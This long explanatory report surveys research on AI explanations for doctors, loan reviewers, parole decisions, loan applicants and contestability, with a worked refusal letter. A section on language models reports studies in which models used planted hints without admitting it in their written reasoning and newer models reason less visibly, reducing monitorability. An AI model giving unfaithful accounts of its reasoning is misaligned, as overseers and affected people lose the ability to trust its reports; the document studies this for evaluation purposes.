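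For doctors, the most important test is whether an explanation helps them reject wrong advice. Mangold and colleagues cite research finding that inaccurate AI recommendations could lead healthcare professionals to wrong diagnoses. A trial comparing doctors with and without an AI tool can't show whether its explanations reduce that harm, because the doctors with the tool get both advice and explanations. A hospital would need to give all the doctors advice, make some of it wrong, and show only half the doctors the explanations. If doctors with explanations accept more of the right advice and just as much of the wrong advice, the explanations have made them more willing to follow advice but no better at catching mistakes.

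It also helps to know what doctors would do with an explanation. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. They showed the doctors a mock-up of a system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers a mock-up of one that places students in computer science courses. They used the answers to catalogue 12 kinds of information and 60 actions people might take with that information.

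Much of this information lies outside the model, so a chart of Shapley values doesn't supply it. The participants most often mentioned references they already trusted, such as treatment guidelines and state teaching standards. Doctors also wanted to know whether colleagues had rejected a recommendation and why. One doctor said a pain specialist's rejection would count for more than a third-year trainee's. Another wanted to see drug costs next to the recommendation to judge whether the patient could afford the treatment.

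Mansi and colleagues sorted the actions into 200 that people take with the system, 270 that they take elsewhere, and 2,190 changes in what they think. The third group includes useful steps, such as comparing the recommendation with what one already knows. It also includes trusting the system more, which one doctor hesitated to call an action. A designer who counted greater trust as success could end up favoring explanations that only reassure people.

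The interviews were about imaginary cases, so they show what people think they would do. The catalogue is most useful for planning a trial. The lender could state in advance that the debt figure should prompt reviewers to open the bank statement, then record how often they open it. If reviewers rarely open it, a better chart won't help much, and the lender might do better to put the statement on the same screen.

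### Calculating the possible benefit in advance

A trial can fail because the explanation is bad, or because the reviewers' decisions had little room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that room before anyone designs a chart.

The researcher first specifies the decision, the possible states of the world, and a payoff for each combination of the two. For the lender, the decision is whether to approve, the state is whether the applicant will repay, and the payoff could be 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The researcher then works out how well an ideal decision-maker would do with a given set of information V:

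R(V) = average over cases of [ the highest expected payoff of any decision, given V ]

This ideal decision-maker knows exactly how the information relates to the outcome and always picks the best option. Two differences then measure the room for improvement:

total potential = R(full file) − R(base rate only)

remaining potential = R(full file) − R(reviewer's own decisions)

Suppose 70% of loan applicants would repay. Someone who knew only this would approve everyone and be right 70% of the time. If an ideal decision-maker with the full file could reach 85%, the most anyone could gain over that baseline is 15 points. The lender then runs a pilot without explanations and finds that 83% is achievable from the reviewers' decisions alone. Explanations could add at most 2 more points, so a trial of them is hardly worth running. If the pilot's figure were 72%, they could add up to 13.

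Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, because software computes it from the file and the model's output, which that person already has and uses perfectly. Explanations can help only because people overlook information or combine it badly. The potential gain therefore depends on the task and the people doing it, and is the same for every explanation method.

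They tried the method on two published experiments. In one, people had to tell deceptive hotel reviews from genuine ones. On their own they did this badly, and their decisions reflected only about a fifth of the useful information in the text. Explanations raised accuracy here, by 10 percentage points when a heatmap highlighted the words that most influenced the model and by 8 points when people saw two similar reviews as examples.

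The real heatmap raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap. Most of the benefit may have come from something other than the model's reasons, perhaps from making people look harder at the text. Without the random condition, researchers would have credited all 10 points to the explanation.

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Most people can do this without help, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that people hadn't already used in their decisions. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this result, but they applied it only after the result was known.

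In Guo and colleagues' medical example, the decision is whether a patient with suspected heart dysfunction should have an invasive test, based on chest X-rays and hospital records. The payoff is 1 for testing a sick patient, 0 for testing a healthy one and 0.5 for not testing. The total potential was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal decision-maker would score from the base rate alone, so explanations had room to help. Examples of similar patients contained more useful information than LIME or Shapley values, but none of the explanations added much to what the doctors' decisions already reflected. A doctor would still have to get most of the benefit from the X-ray. They derived the doctors' decisions from radiology reports with a set of rules, rather than using real testing decisions.

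The last example is an audit of a language model. Guo and colleagues trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and the task was to tell which model had written a given text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, each with a short description in words. The possible benefit grew as the explanation listed more patterns, up to three, and then levelled off. With three patterns, the explanation contained nearly all the information needed for the task.

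The actual benefit was much smaller. Accuracy did not improve with one or two patterns, and rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five patterns, respectively. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. The result shows that an explanation can contain the answer without the reader finding it, but a human auditor or a stronger model might have found more.

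The method needs cases with known outcomes, which a lender lacks for the people it refused. With complex data such as X-rays, every case is unique, so the ideal decision-maker could memorise the outcomes. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the estimate then depends partly on the grouping. The method is still much cheaper than a trial, and it makes a null result easier to interpret. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Some of those experiments may have used tasks like the beer reviews, where no explanation could have helped much.

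### Fairness explanations and parole

Explanations might also make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the US, none of them parole experts, to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real criminal records. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with AI advice plus a chart presented as showing how biased the AI was towards an ethnic group. The order of the three conditions varied. The advice was artificial and right half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts.

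Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. But the average difference between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 points without help to 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with the fairness chart. The chart improved most of the fairness measures significantly compared with unaided decisions, but only marginally compared with unexplained AI advice.

The number of decisions could account for this pattern. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each participant's gap and ignored its direction, so luck always pushes the average above zero, and it does so most when there are few decisions. Imagine a participant with no bias at all, who has a 60% chance of being right about every candidate:

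| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap between races | Gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| AI advice and fairness chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The measured gaps shrink about as fast as they would if nobody's behaviour had changed. Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect when they simulated the design beforehand. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Repeating it with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether they did.

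They also found that denials became more accurate. The average share of a participant's denials that were right rose from 45% to 53% and then to 63%. Small numbers may be distorting this result too. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if 60% of all decisions were right, more than 55% of all denials must have been right. An average of 45% suggests that participants who denied very few people lowered the average, which happens most easily with only eight decisions.

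Even if the benefit is real, it can't have come from accurate information about the AI, because the charts were random. They may have reminded people to watch for bias. If so, a sentence at the top of the screen might have the same effect and would be easier to use. Participants rated usability at 73 out of 100 with plain AI advice and 65 with the charts. The charts didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, so there is no clear sign that they reduced automation bias.

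### When explanations help and when they only reassure

Explanations helped most clearly in the hotel review experiment, where people were bad at the task and the useful clues were in the text in front of them. Highlighting drew their attention to words they could judge for themselves. Explanations did little in the sentiment task, where people already knew what to look for. They should therefore help a lender's new reviewers more than its experienced ones, and help more with complicated files than with simple ones.

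Researchers disagree about whether an explanation is useful only if a reviewer can check it. Guo and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's advice, but reply that information can also help by showing when to rely on the model less. For example, a note that the lender has seen very few applicants like this one gives the reviewer a reason to study the file, even though it doesn't show whether the score is right. Both kinds of explanation help by prompting her to return to the evidence. Explanations are most dangerous when she treats them as a substitute for the evidence, as some of the ward managers may have done with the shift plan.

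The loan applicant's case shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the software did count one of her loans twice. The chart that compares her with the average applicant shows her years in the job as the main reason for the refusal and her debts as the smallest. The chart is faithful to the formula, but it draws the reviewer's attention to her short time in the job, which is correct, and away from her debts, the one figure that is wrong. He is likely to accept the refusal and feel surer of it than before.

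From a counterfactual explanation, a reviewer would learn that she would have passed with debts of 7. If her bank statement shows that she owes only 6, he knows that the difference matters. The chart might be the better guide to a different error, such as a missing year of employment. The lender should plant the kinds of errors that its software makes and test both explanations on them. If the counterfactual helps reviewers catch more errors while the chart only makes them more confident, the lender should drop the chart, even if reviewers prefer it.

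## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A reviewer who doubts a loan applicant's score can check the bank statements, while the applicant usually gets only a letter. She can't compare her case with other people's and may not know how a scoring formula works, but she knows her own finances better than the lender does, and a good explanation lets her use that knowledge.

### What lay people learn from explanations

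Researchers often just ask people whether an explanation helped. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants looked at charts that explain AI outputs. They rated their understanding at 3.96 out of 5 when the chart came with an explanation written by a language model, and 3.61 when it didn't. Their trust also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01. But people can think they understand something when they don't, so these ratings don't show whether anyone understood the AI better.

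In a stricter test, called forward simulation, people have to predict the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants see line charts overlaid with a heatmap and guess how an AI will classify each one. They learn the AI's answer after each guess during training, but not during the test. The researchers deliberately made some heatmaps less accurate, so the overlap between heatmap and the part of the chart that mattered ranged from 55% to 100%. This design can show whether people learn more from a more faithful explanation.

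*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared giving no explanation with giving feature importance scores (computed as Shapley values), point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives one altered case, such as "an income of 34 and debts of 9" for our applicant. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as "an income of 34 to 36 and debts of 7 to 9", and every combination within the ranges would pass.

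The 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI. For the first 20 houses, they saw the AI's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price. The table shows how much each explanation changed their error compared with no explanation, in units of roughly one standard deviation. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect.

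| Explanation | Change in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

The three kinds of explanation that Röber and colleagues tested did not differ significantly from one another, so their conclusion that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior is too strong. Only the interval counterfactuals beat having no explanation, and the point counterfactuals came close.

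For the next 20 houses, participants guessed the AI's price before seeing it, and none of the explanations made their guesses significantly better. In the last 30 rounds, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, but this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own estimates, so the intervals may have improved the first set of estimates just by persuading people to stay closer to the AI's price.

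People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit card limit. Seven of them assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important reasons for the decision. If our applicant reads that debts of 7 would have got her the loan, she could easily conclude that debt was the main reason for the refusal, although it was the smallest one in the comparison with the average applicant.

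Four of the nine participants misread feature importance as a guide to what to change. One thought that features counting against the applicant must be too low and should be raised. Debt counts against our applicant, so by that reasoning she should borrow more. Showing participants several explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes, and some took the extra explanations as confirmation.

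Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each answered ten questions, six of which had the right answer "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only feature importance got 49.3% right overall. They got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, which implies they got about 37% of the others right. Another group first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and scored 61.5%. When the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could, the score was 76.0%.

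Participants could not use the chatbot during the test, so they had to remember what they had learned. Some may have learned only that "cannot tell" was often a safe answer, but participants' accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, to about 80%. A lender could apply the idea without a chatbot by stating in the letter what the explanation doesn't show.

### Spotting a wrong decision

The applicant mainly needs to notice if the lender has made a mistake about her, not to predict the formula's scores for other people. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an FCA research note, tested whether 8,860 UK adults could notice such mistakes. Participants imagined that they were the applicant in five credit decisions and either accepted or challenged each one. They earned money for right answers.

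Three of the decisions were wrong. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, the algorithm relied on a single feature and did not use the applicant's income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant features, including an income of £280,000. The table shows how many people challenged each wrong decision, and how many felt confident that they could challenge a decision they disagreed with. The lower rows give the difference from the top row in percentage points.

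| Explanation | Wrong data | Too much weight on one feature | Relevant features ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the features used, with their importance | +2 | −6 | −11 | +6 |
| Features used, importance, averages and sources | +2 | −6 | −15 | +4 |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 0 | −18 | −20 | +4 |

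People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more confident and noticed fewer flaws in it. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. Wrong data may have been slightly easier to spot in a shorter list because there was less to check.

Of the participants who saw the full data, 94% accepted a correct refusal, so they weren't just challenging every decision. But the 92% who challenged a refusal based on wrong data is probably a higher share than a lender would see, because participants had the correct details in front of them, while a real applicant has to remember her debts or look them up. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show how much any of these explanations helped.

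### Blind readers and people with little numeracy

A blind applicant can't use a bar chart without a good description of it. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Three mentioned accessibility, mainly for colour-blind people, and only one included participants who reported a visual impairment.

Peixoto and colleagues also held an online session with two blind people and one person with low vision, who tried LIME and Shapley-value explanations of traffic forecasts. All three found that the simplified versions gave them a better overall understanding than the detailed ones. The participants preferred paragraphs or short lists to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture even when software read out the row headings. The researchers acknowledge that three opinions are too few for a general rule,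 but a lender can write its letter as plain text at almost no cost.

There is even less evidence on people who struggle with numbers. Nearly everyone in Röber and colleagues' experiment had a university degree, and only three participants had stopped at high school. Belton and colleagues compared age groups and found that people aged 18 to 24 judged the fewest decisions correctly (77%), but age is a poor guide to numeracy. A counterfactual in whole euros is probably easier to understand than a Shapley value, but the lender would have to test that on people who find numbers difficult.

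### Different information for recourse and contestation

Our applicant could get her loan through either recourse or contestation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right, while a person contesting it believes she would have repaid all along.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is usually cooperative, while contestation is adversarial. A lender has little to lose by telling an applicant to pay off her debts, but it may face a legal claim if she finds a mistake. For recourse, she needs to know about things she can change, such as debt, whereas a complaint about discrimination is usually about something she can't easily change, such as her age or race.

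Even for recourse, a counterfactual can mislead if changing one feature also changes another. Our applicant would pass with an income of 40 if everything else stayed the same. But if she got that income by changing employers, her time in the job would fall from one year to zero, so she would score 40 + 40 − 24 + 0 = 56 and the lender would refuse her again.

### Four levels of contestability

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that an explanation must allow a person to challenge the decision, so it matters which explanations can do that. Freiesleben and colleagues start by defining what it means for a decision to be wrong by the lender's own standards. They distinguish three decisions, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse:

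d* = 1 if the applicant would repay

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x is the applicant's true features, p(x) is the real chance that someone with those features repays, and τ is the lowest chance the lender will accept. The lender doesn't know x or p for certain, so it bases its actual decision, d̂, on the recorded features x̃ and a model p̂ that estimates the chance of repayment. Comparing these decisions gives four levels, with the strongest grounds for a challenge at the top.

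| Level | Definition | What it means for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d* | The lender refused her, but she would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | Her true features justify a loan at the risk the lender accepts |
| Somewhere contestability | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z near x̃ | The lender would decide wrongly about someone like her |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z near x̃ | The model misjudges the risk of someone like her |

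"Normative" refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is fair. The two "somewhere" levels are weak grounds for a challenge because most models make some mistakes near any given person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors reach only these two levels, even when the applicant combines them with correct intuitions about lending.

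One counterfactual is that our applicant would have got the loan with debts of 7. She might object that two people who differ by only 5,000 euros of debt should get the same decision. If she is right, the lender is wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be approving the person with debts of 7, in which case the lender should refuse both.

Suppose the lender used a complex model, and LIME gave debt a positive weight, as if owing more made people safer borrowers. If LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, the model must be misjudging at least one person whose data is similar to the applicant's. However, the error may be too small to change any decision. It may even have helped the applicant by raising her score because of her debt.

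An anchor can conflict with an applicant's belief about who should get a loan. She may think that anyone who owes less than half their annual income should get one, and she owes 12 against an income of 30. She learns from the anchor "income of 30 or less and no more than one year in the job" that the lender refuses nearly everyone who meets those conditions. If her rule had no exceptions, the refusal alone would contradict it, and she wouldn't need the anchor. But rules of thumb usually have exceptions, and she can't tell from the anchor whether she is one.

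### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: disagreement between equally good models, overlooked facts and wrong data.

A lender that trains a model makes many arbitrary choices along the way, and slightly different choices often produce a model that predicts just as well. Suppose the formula 45 + income − 1.5 × debt + 3 × years were as accurate as the lender's own. It would give our applicant exactly 60 points, and she would pass. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and Freiesleben and colleagues measure it by the size of the minority:

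θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

If 35 of 100 equally good models approve her and 65 refuse her, θ is 35%. Whichever decision is right for someone with her features, at least 35 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. This doesn't mean there is a 35% chance that her refusal was wrong, because the 65 models that refused her could all be right. Such a split is a good reason for a person to review her case, but a weaker reason to approve her automatically. Even when all the models agree, they could be wrong, because they may have learned from the same flawed data.

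Overlooked facts are facts that the formula leaves out. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who can show early drafts of the essay. Our applicant might have repaid two earlier loans on time. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more facts never increase the average number of mistakes an ideal predictor makes. A real loan officer could still give too much weight to a moving but irrelevant story. The applicant also has to argue why the fact matters, because the lender has no model that includes it.

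Wrong data is the simplest case. If the applicant can prove that the lender's data about her is wrong, and the lender's own model would approve her with the correct data, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without questioning its model. To find out whether the model would approve her, she needs to see her data and have the lender rerun the model with the corrections.

### One wrong debt and three letters

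Suppose again that the software has counted one of the applicant's loans twice, so her debts are really 6 and the lender should have approved her with 62 points. Whether she finds out depends on what is in the letter. For comparison, the table includes a second error, in which her debts really are 12 but she has been in her job for four years, not one. Her true score would again be 62.

| Content of the letter | Debts recorded as 12 instead of 6 | Job recorded as one year instead of four |
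|---|---|---|
| "With an income of 40, we would have approved you" | She can't tell | She can't tell |
| "With debts of 7, we would have approved you" | She notices, because she owes 6 | She can't tell |
| "We used an income of 30, debts of 12 and one year in your job" | She notices | She notices |

The sentence about income is faithful to the model, but the applicant might spend years trying to earn another 10,000 euros when she already qualifies. The sentence about debt helps her only because the lender happened to choose the feature with the error.

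Huang and Grote make the same point with Aisha, a fictional mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it happens to mention that ratio. They recommend that the bank confirm the whole record with her and rerun the application if anything is wrong.

A list of totals may still not be enough for a person to spot an error. Someone with several loans might accept "debts of 12,000 euros" as roughly right, even if the lender counted one loan twice. If the lender lists each loan separately, she can see the duplicate.

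### The case for better counterfactuals

Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual is a poor basis for challenging a decision, but they think counterfactuals can support a challenge if the person can choose them and has help. They disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues partly about how much a challenge has to prove. Huang and Grote require only evidence serious enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that would justify overturning the decision. A reason to suspect that the system makes an error on some case similar to the applicant's might meet the lower standard.

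Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is about the person's own case, and Huang and Grote think it may be sufficient grounds for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections, so their proofs don't rule this out.

Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was repeatedly turned down for low-skill jobs by employers that used a personality test. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his illness explained the result and did not affect his work.

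An employer could also avoid giving the revealing counterfactual by choosing a harmless one, such as "with a PhD, you would have got the job". Giving people every relevant counterfactual takes a lot of work, because characteristics have to be checked in combination. A woman who isn't white might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were different, but accepted if both were. Checking two protected characteristics therefore takes three counterfactuals, and checking five takes 31. Even a full set would miss any disadvantage that our lender's points for years in a job create for young people, because changing only the applicant's age would never change her score.

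Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with a case worker to help them choose. The limit protects the privacy of people in the training data and makes the model harder to copy. If the model returned scores, four well-chosen questions would be enough to work out the whole loan formula.

The case worker matters because people may not know which of their circumstances are relevant. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. To point this out, he has to know about both the diet and the disease. Xuan and colleagues' interviews also suggest that answers alone are not enough,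 because people who could question a chatbot often kept their earlier misunderstandings.

Huang and Grote do not estimate the cost of case workers. A small lender could start with a trained employee who answers the phone and has permission to rerun an application.

### Why institutions might owe people an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation because they need it for what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Huang and Grote describe her view, people need to understand the rules that govern them well enough to pursue their goals and contest decisions that go wrong. On this view, our applicant would have a claim to an explanation even if the lender's model were very accurate, because she has to plan her life around its decisions.

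Huang and Grote also describe her critics. Some object that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions, which often give poor reasons. Others doubt that lay people know enough about statistics to use the explanations. These critics would rather have experts assess the effects of AI systems on society, or have independent bodies check that the systems are safe, as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that such alternatives leave individuals with no way to act for themselves.

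The experiments support part of each position. People learned little about how a model behaves in general, so they need experts to check it. But more than nine in ten spotted wrong data about the person they were imagining they were. If the software has counted a loan twice, independent experts would be unlikely to find the error, but the applicant can find it in a minute if the lender shows her the list.

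### What to put in a refusal letter

The letter should start with the decision and the data behind it, because wrong data is the error applicants are best placed to find. It should list each debt separately and give the source of every figure. It should then ask for missing facts and name someone who can overturn the decision. It can leave out the exact formula, since people in Belton and colleagues' experiment noticed fewer errors when they saw the decision rule.

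For recourse, the letter should give one counterfactual for each feature the applicant can change, so that the lender can't pick the most convenient one. It should also state what these figures don't show and how long they remain valid. A reader who is good at algebra could work out the lender's formula from the figures, which is a real drawback if the lender wants to keep it secret.

The lender could leave the share of models that disagree out of the letter, because applicants might misread it, and use that figure to decide which refusals a person should review again. Before sending the letter to everyone, the lender should plant errors in some test letters and count how many readers find them. The test should include people who use screen readers and people who find numbers difficult.

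A letter to our applicant could look like this:

> Dear Ms Novak,
>
> We have decided not to offer you a loan. A computer formula scored your application, and a member of our staff confirmed the result.
>
> Please check the information we used:
>
> - Income: 30,000 euros a year, from your payslips.
> - Debts: 12,000 euros in total, from the credit register, which lists two car loans of 6,000 euros each from Delta Bank.
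> - Time in your job: one year, from your application form.
>
> If anything is wrong or out of date, please call or write to us. You don't have to prove that the mistake affected our decision. We will check it, score your application again and send you the result within ten working days.
>
> Please also tell us about anything important to your finances that is not on this list, such as other loans you have repaid on time. Anna Weber, a senior loan officer, will consider what you send and can change the decision. You can ask her for a review even if all the information is correct.
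>
> If our information is correct, we would have approved you with any one of these changes:
>
> - debts of 7,000 euros or less
> - an income of 40,000 euros or more in your current job
> - an income of 44,000 euros or more in a new job, because your time in the job would start again from zero
> - three and a half years or more in your current job.
>
> These figures do not show which of the three facts counted most against you. They apply only to you, and only if your other information stays the same. We will honour them for six months, even if we change our formula.
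>
> You can call Anna Weber on the number at the top of this letter. She can also read the letter to you or send it in large print.

The applicant has only one car loan, and she can see from the list that the lender has counted it twice.

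## Explaining systems built on language models

Suppose the lender also has a language model read each applicant's bank statements and write a short note for the reviewer, ending with a recommendation to approve or refuse. The model recommends refusing our applicant. Her statements contain 3,000 words, and the reviewer wants to know which of them affected the recommendation.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens before it. Shapley values don't suit this kind of input because it has no separate feature for something like income. If every word counts as a feature, KernelSHAP needs thousands of runs of the model to explain a single recommendation. The engineer would also need a baseline, but a text such as a bank statement has no average version to use as one. Deleting "not" from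 "has not missed a payment" reverses the meaning, and replacing it with a blank produces text unlike most of the model's training data.

The output is also harder to explain. The loan formula returns one number, while the note might be a hundred words long, and the model could have expressed the same recommendation in many ways. An attribution method explains one number at a time, so explaining the probability of the word "refuse" leaves the rest of the note unexplained.

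The engineer can still treat larger pieces of text as features. She could delete one transaction or one month, rerun the model several times (its answers can vary from run to run) and count how often the recommendation changes. This counterfactual test works as well here as it did for the formula. But it is slow when the recommendation depends on a pattern across many transactions, such as spending that rises every month, and the engineer has to guess which pieces to delete. Companies therefore also use three other sources of explanation: the model's stated reasons, a second language model that describes the system, and tools that read the model's internal activity.

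### The model's own stated reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This reasoning is more likely to be faithful than reasons written afterwards, because it is part of the model's input when it produces the answer. But the model can also use information that it never writes down.

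Researchers test for this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is very probably the cause, because nothing else in the question changed. The researchers then read the reasoning to see whether it mentions relying on the hint:

reveal rate = answers that admit using the hint / answers that the hint changed

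The lender could run the same test by adding a line to the file such as "the branch manager doubts this applicant". If adding the line changes the model's recommendation from approval to refusal, but the note mentions only her debts, the note is plausible but unfaithful.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which tested six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off far below 100%.

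Those models are now several generations old, and they could easily use the hints without writing out any reasoning. A model doing a long calculation may have to write more of it down. The result is still relevant to the lender, because a model can use a single damaging remark in a file just as easily as a planted hint.

Newer models may put less of their thinking in writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and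 whether it is working as intended.

Neither finding comes from a repeat of the hint test. A newer model might mention hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did and still solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. But a model that needs less written reasoning can leave more out of it, so the lender shouldn't assume that a better model gives more complete reasons.

The reviewer can check each claim in the note. If it says that the applicant's income fell in March, he can look at the March statement. To find out whether the fall affected the recommendation, an engineer can change the figure and rerun the model. Neither check will reveal a reason that the note leaves out, such as the branch manager's remark.

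### Having a language model describe another system

A lender could keep its scoring model and use a language model only to put the explanation into words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports an experiment in which this raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust, but a test based on such ratings can miss whether people actually understood the explanation.

The researchers registered their plan in advance. All 128 participants saw seven charts, including Shapley-value plots, LIME output and a heatmap of a circuit board, both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were similar to those of the full group. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most from the text.

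The experiment did not measure whether participants understood the charts correctly, noticed errors or relied on the predictions when they should. A good explanation of a wrong prediction should lower trust, so a general rise in trust isn't clearly a benefit. Nearly all of the rise was associated with higher ratings of understanding, and the researchers accept that this understanding may have been an illusion.

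The texts may also have raised trust by promoting the tool. The language model had instructions to present the chart as a decision support tool and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. In the text about the circuit board, it wrote that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust heatmaps in general, but not evidence of whether this circuit board is faulty. An earlier run with 63 people and a much older model, GPT-4o, raised understanding by 0.43 points and trust by 0.30, compared with 0.35 and 0.26 in the main experiment. This suggests that these ratings are a poor way to tell a better explainer from a worse one.

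### Right reasons and useless advice

Even a true explanation can be useless to the applicant as advice. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with two rules: it refuses anyone with debts above 10,000 euros and anyone with less than two years in their job. An applicant with debts of 12,000 euros and one year in her job breaks both rules. A language model writes to her, "We refused your application because your debts are above 10,000 euros." This is true, but if she pays off her debts and reapplies the next month, the lender will refuse her again because she still hasn't been in her job for two years.

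Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested how often language models make this mistake. The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision:

RV = 1 if D(y) = approve for some y that differs from x only in the cited facts

Here x is the person's case, D is the rule system and y is an altered case. Facts that define the request, such as the loan amount, don't count, because changing them makes it a different request. An explanation passes exactly when it cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. To pass, our applicant's letter would have to mention both her debts and her job.

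A single reason can be enough if the reasons overlap. Suppose both rules applied only to people with an income below 35, and the applicant earns 30. A letter that cites her income and her debts would pass, because neither rule would apply to her if she earned 35. The measure is lenient, since she might pay off her debts instead and still be refused.

Arunkumar V applied it to seven sets of rules, taken from computer access control and from US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more independent reasons. In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home. The model Gemma-4-12B gave the family only the first reason.

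The study tested 20 language models on refusals with several reasons. The five most capable commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, while small open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. Switching on reasoning raised the rate for four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. But when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

Most of these models could read the rules. Gemma-4-31B, one of the best open models, fell from 97% to 58% when it saw only the request and the decision. The situation is similar when a lender asks a language model to explain a score it can't inspect.

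Asking the models what the person should change made almost no difference. Asking them to name every rule that caused the refusal raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models with much room to improve, but the small models' explanations became longer and usually included more irrelevant facts. Computing the reasons with software and giving the language model the whole list worked best, with three small models averaging 95%.

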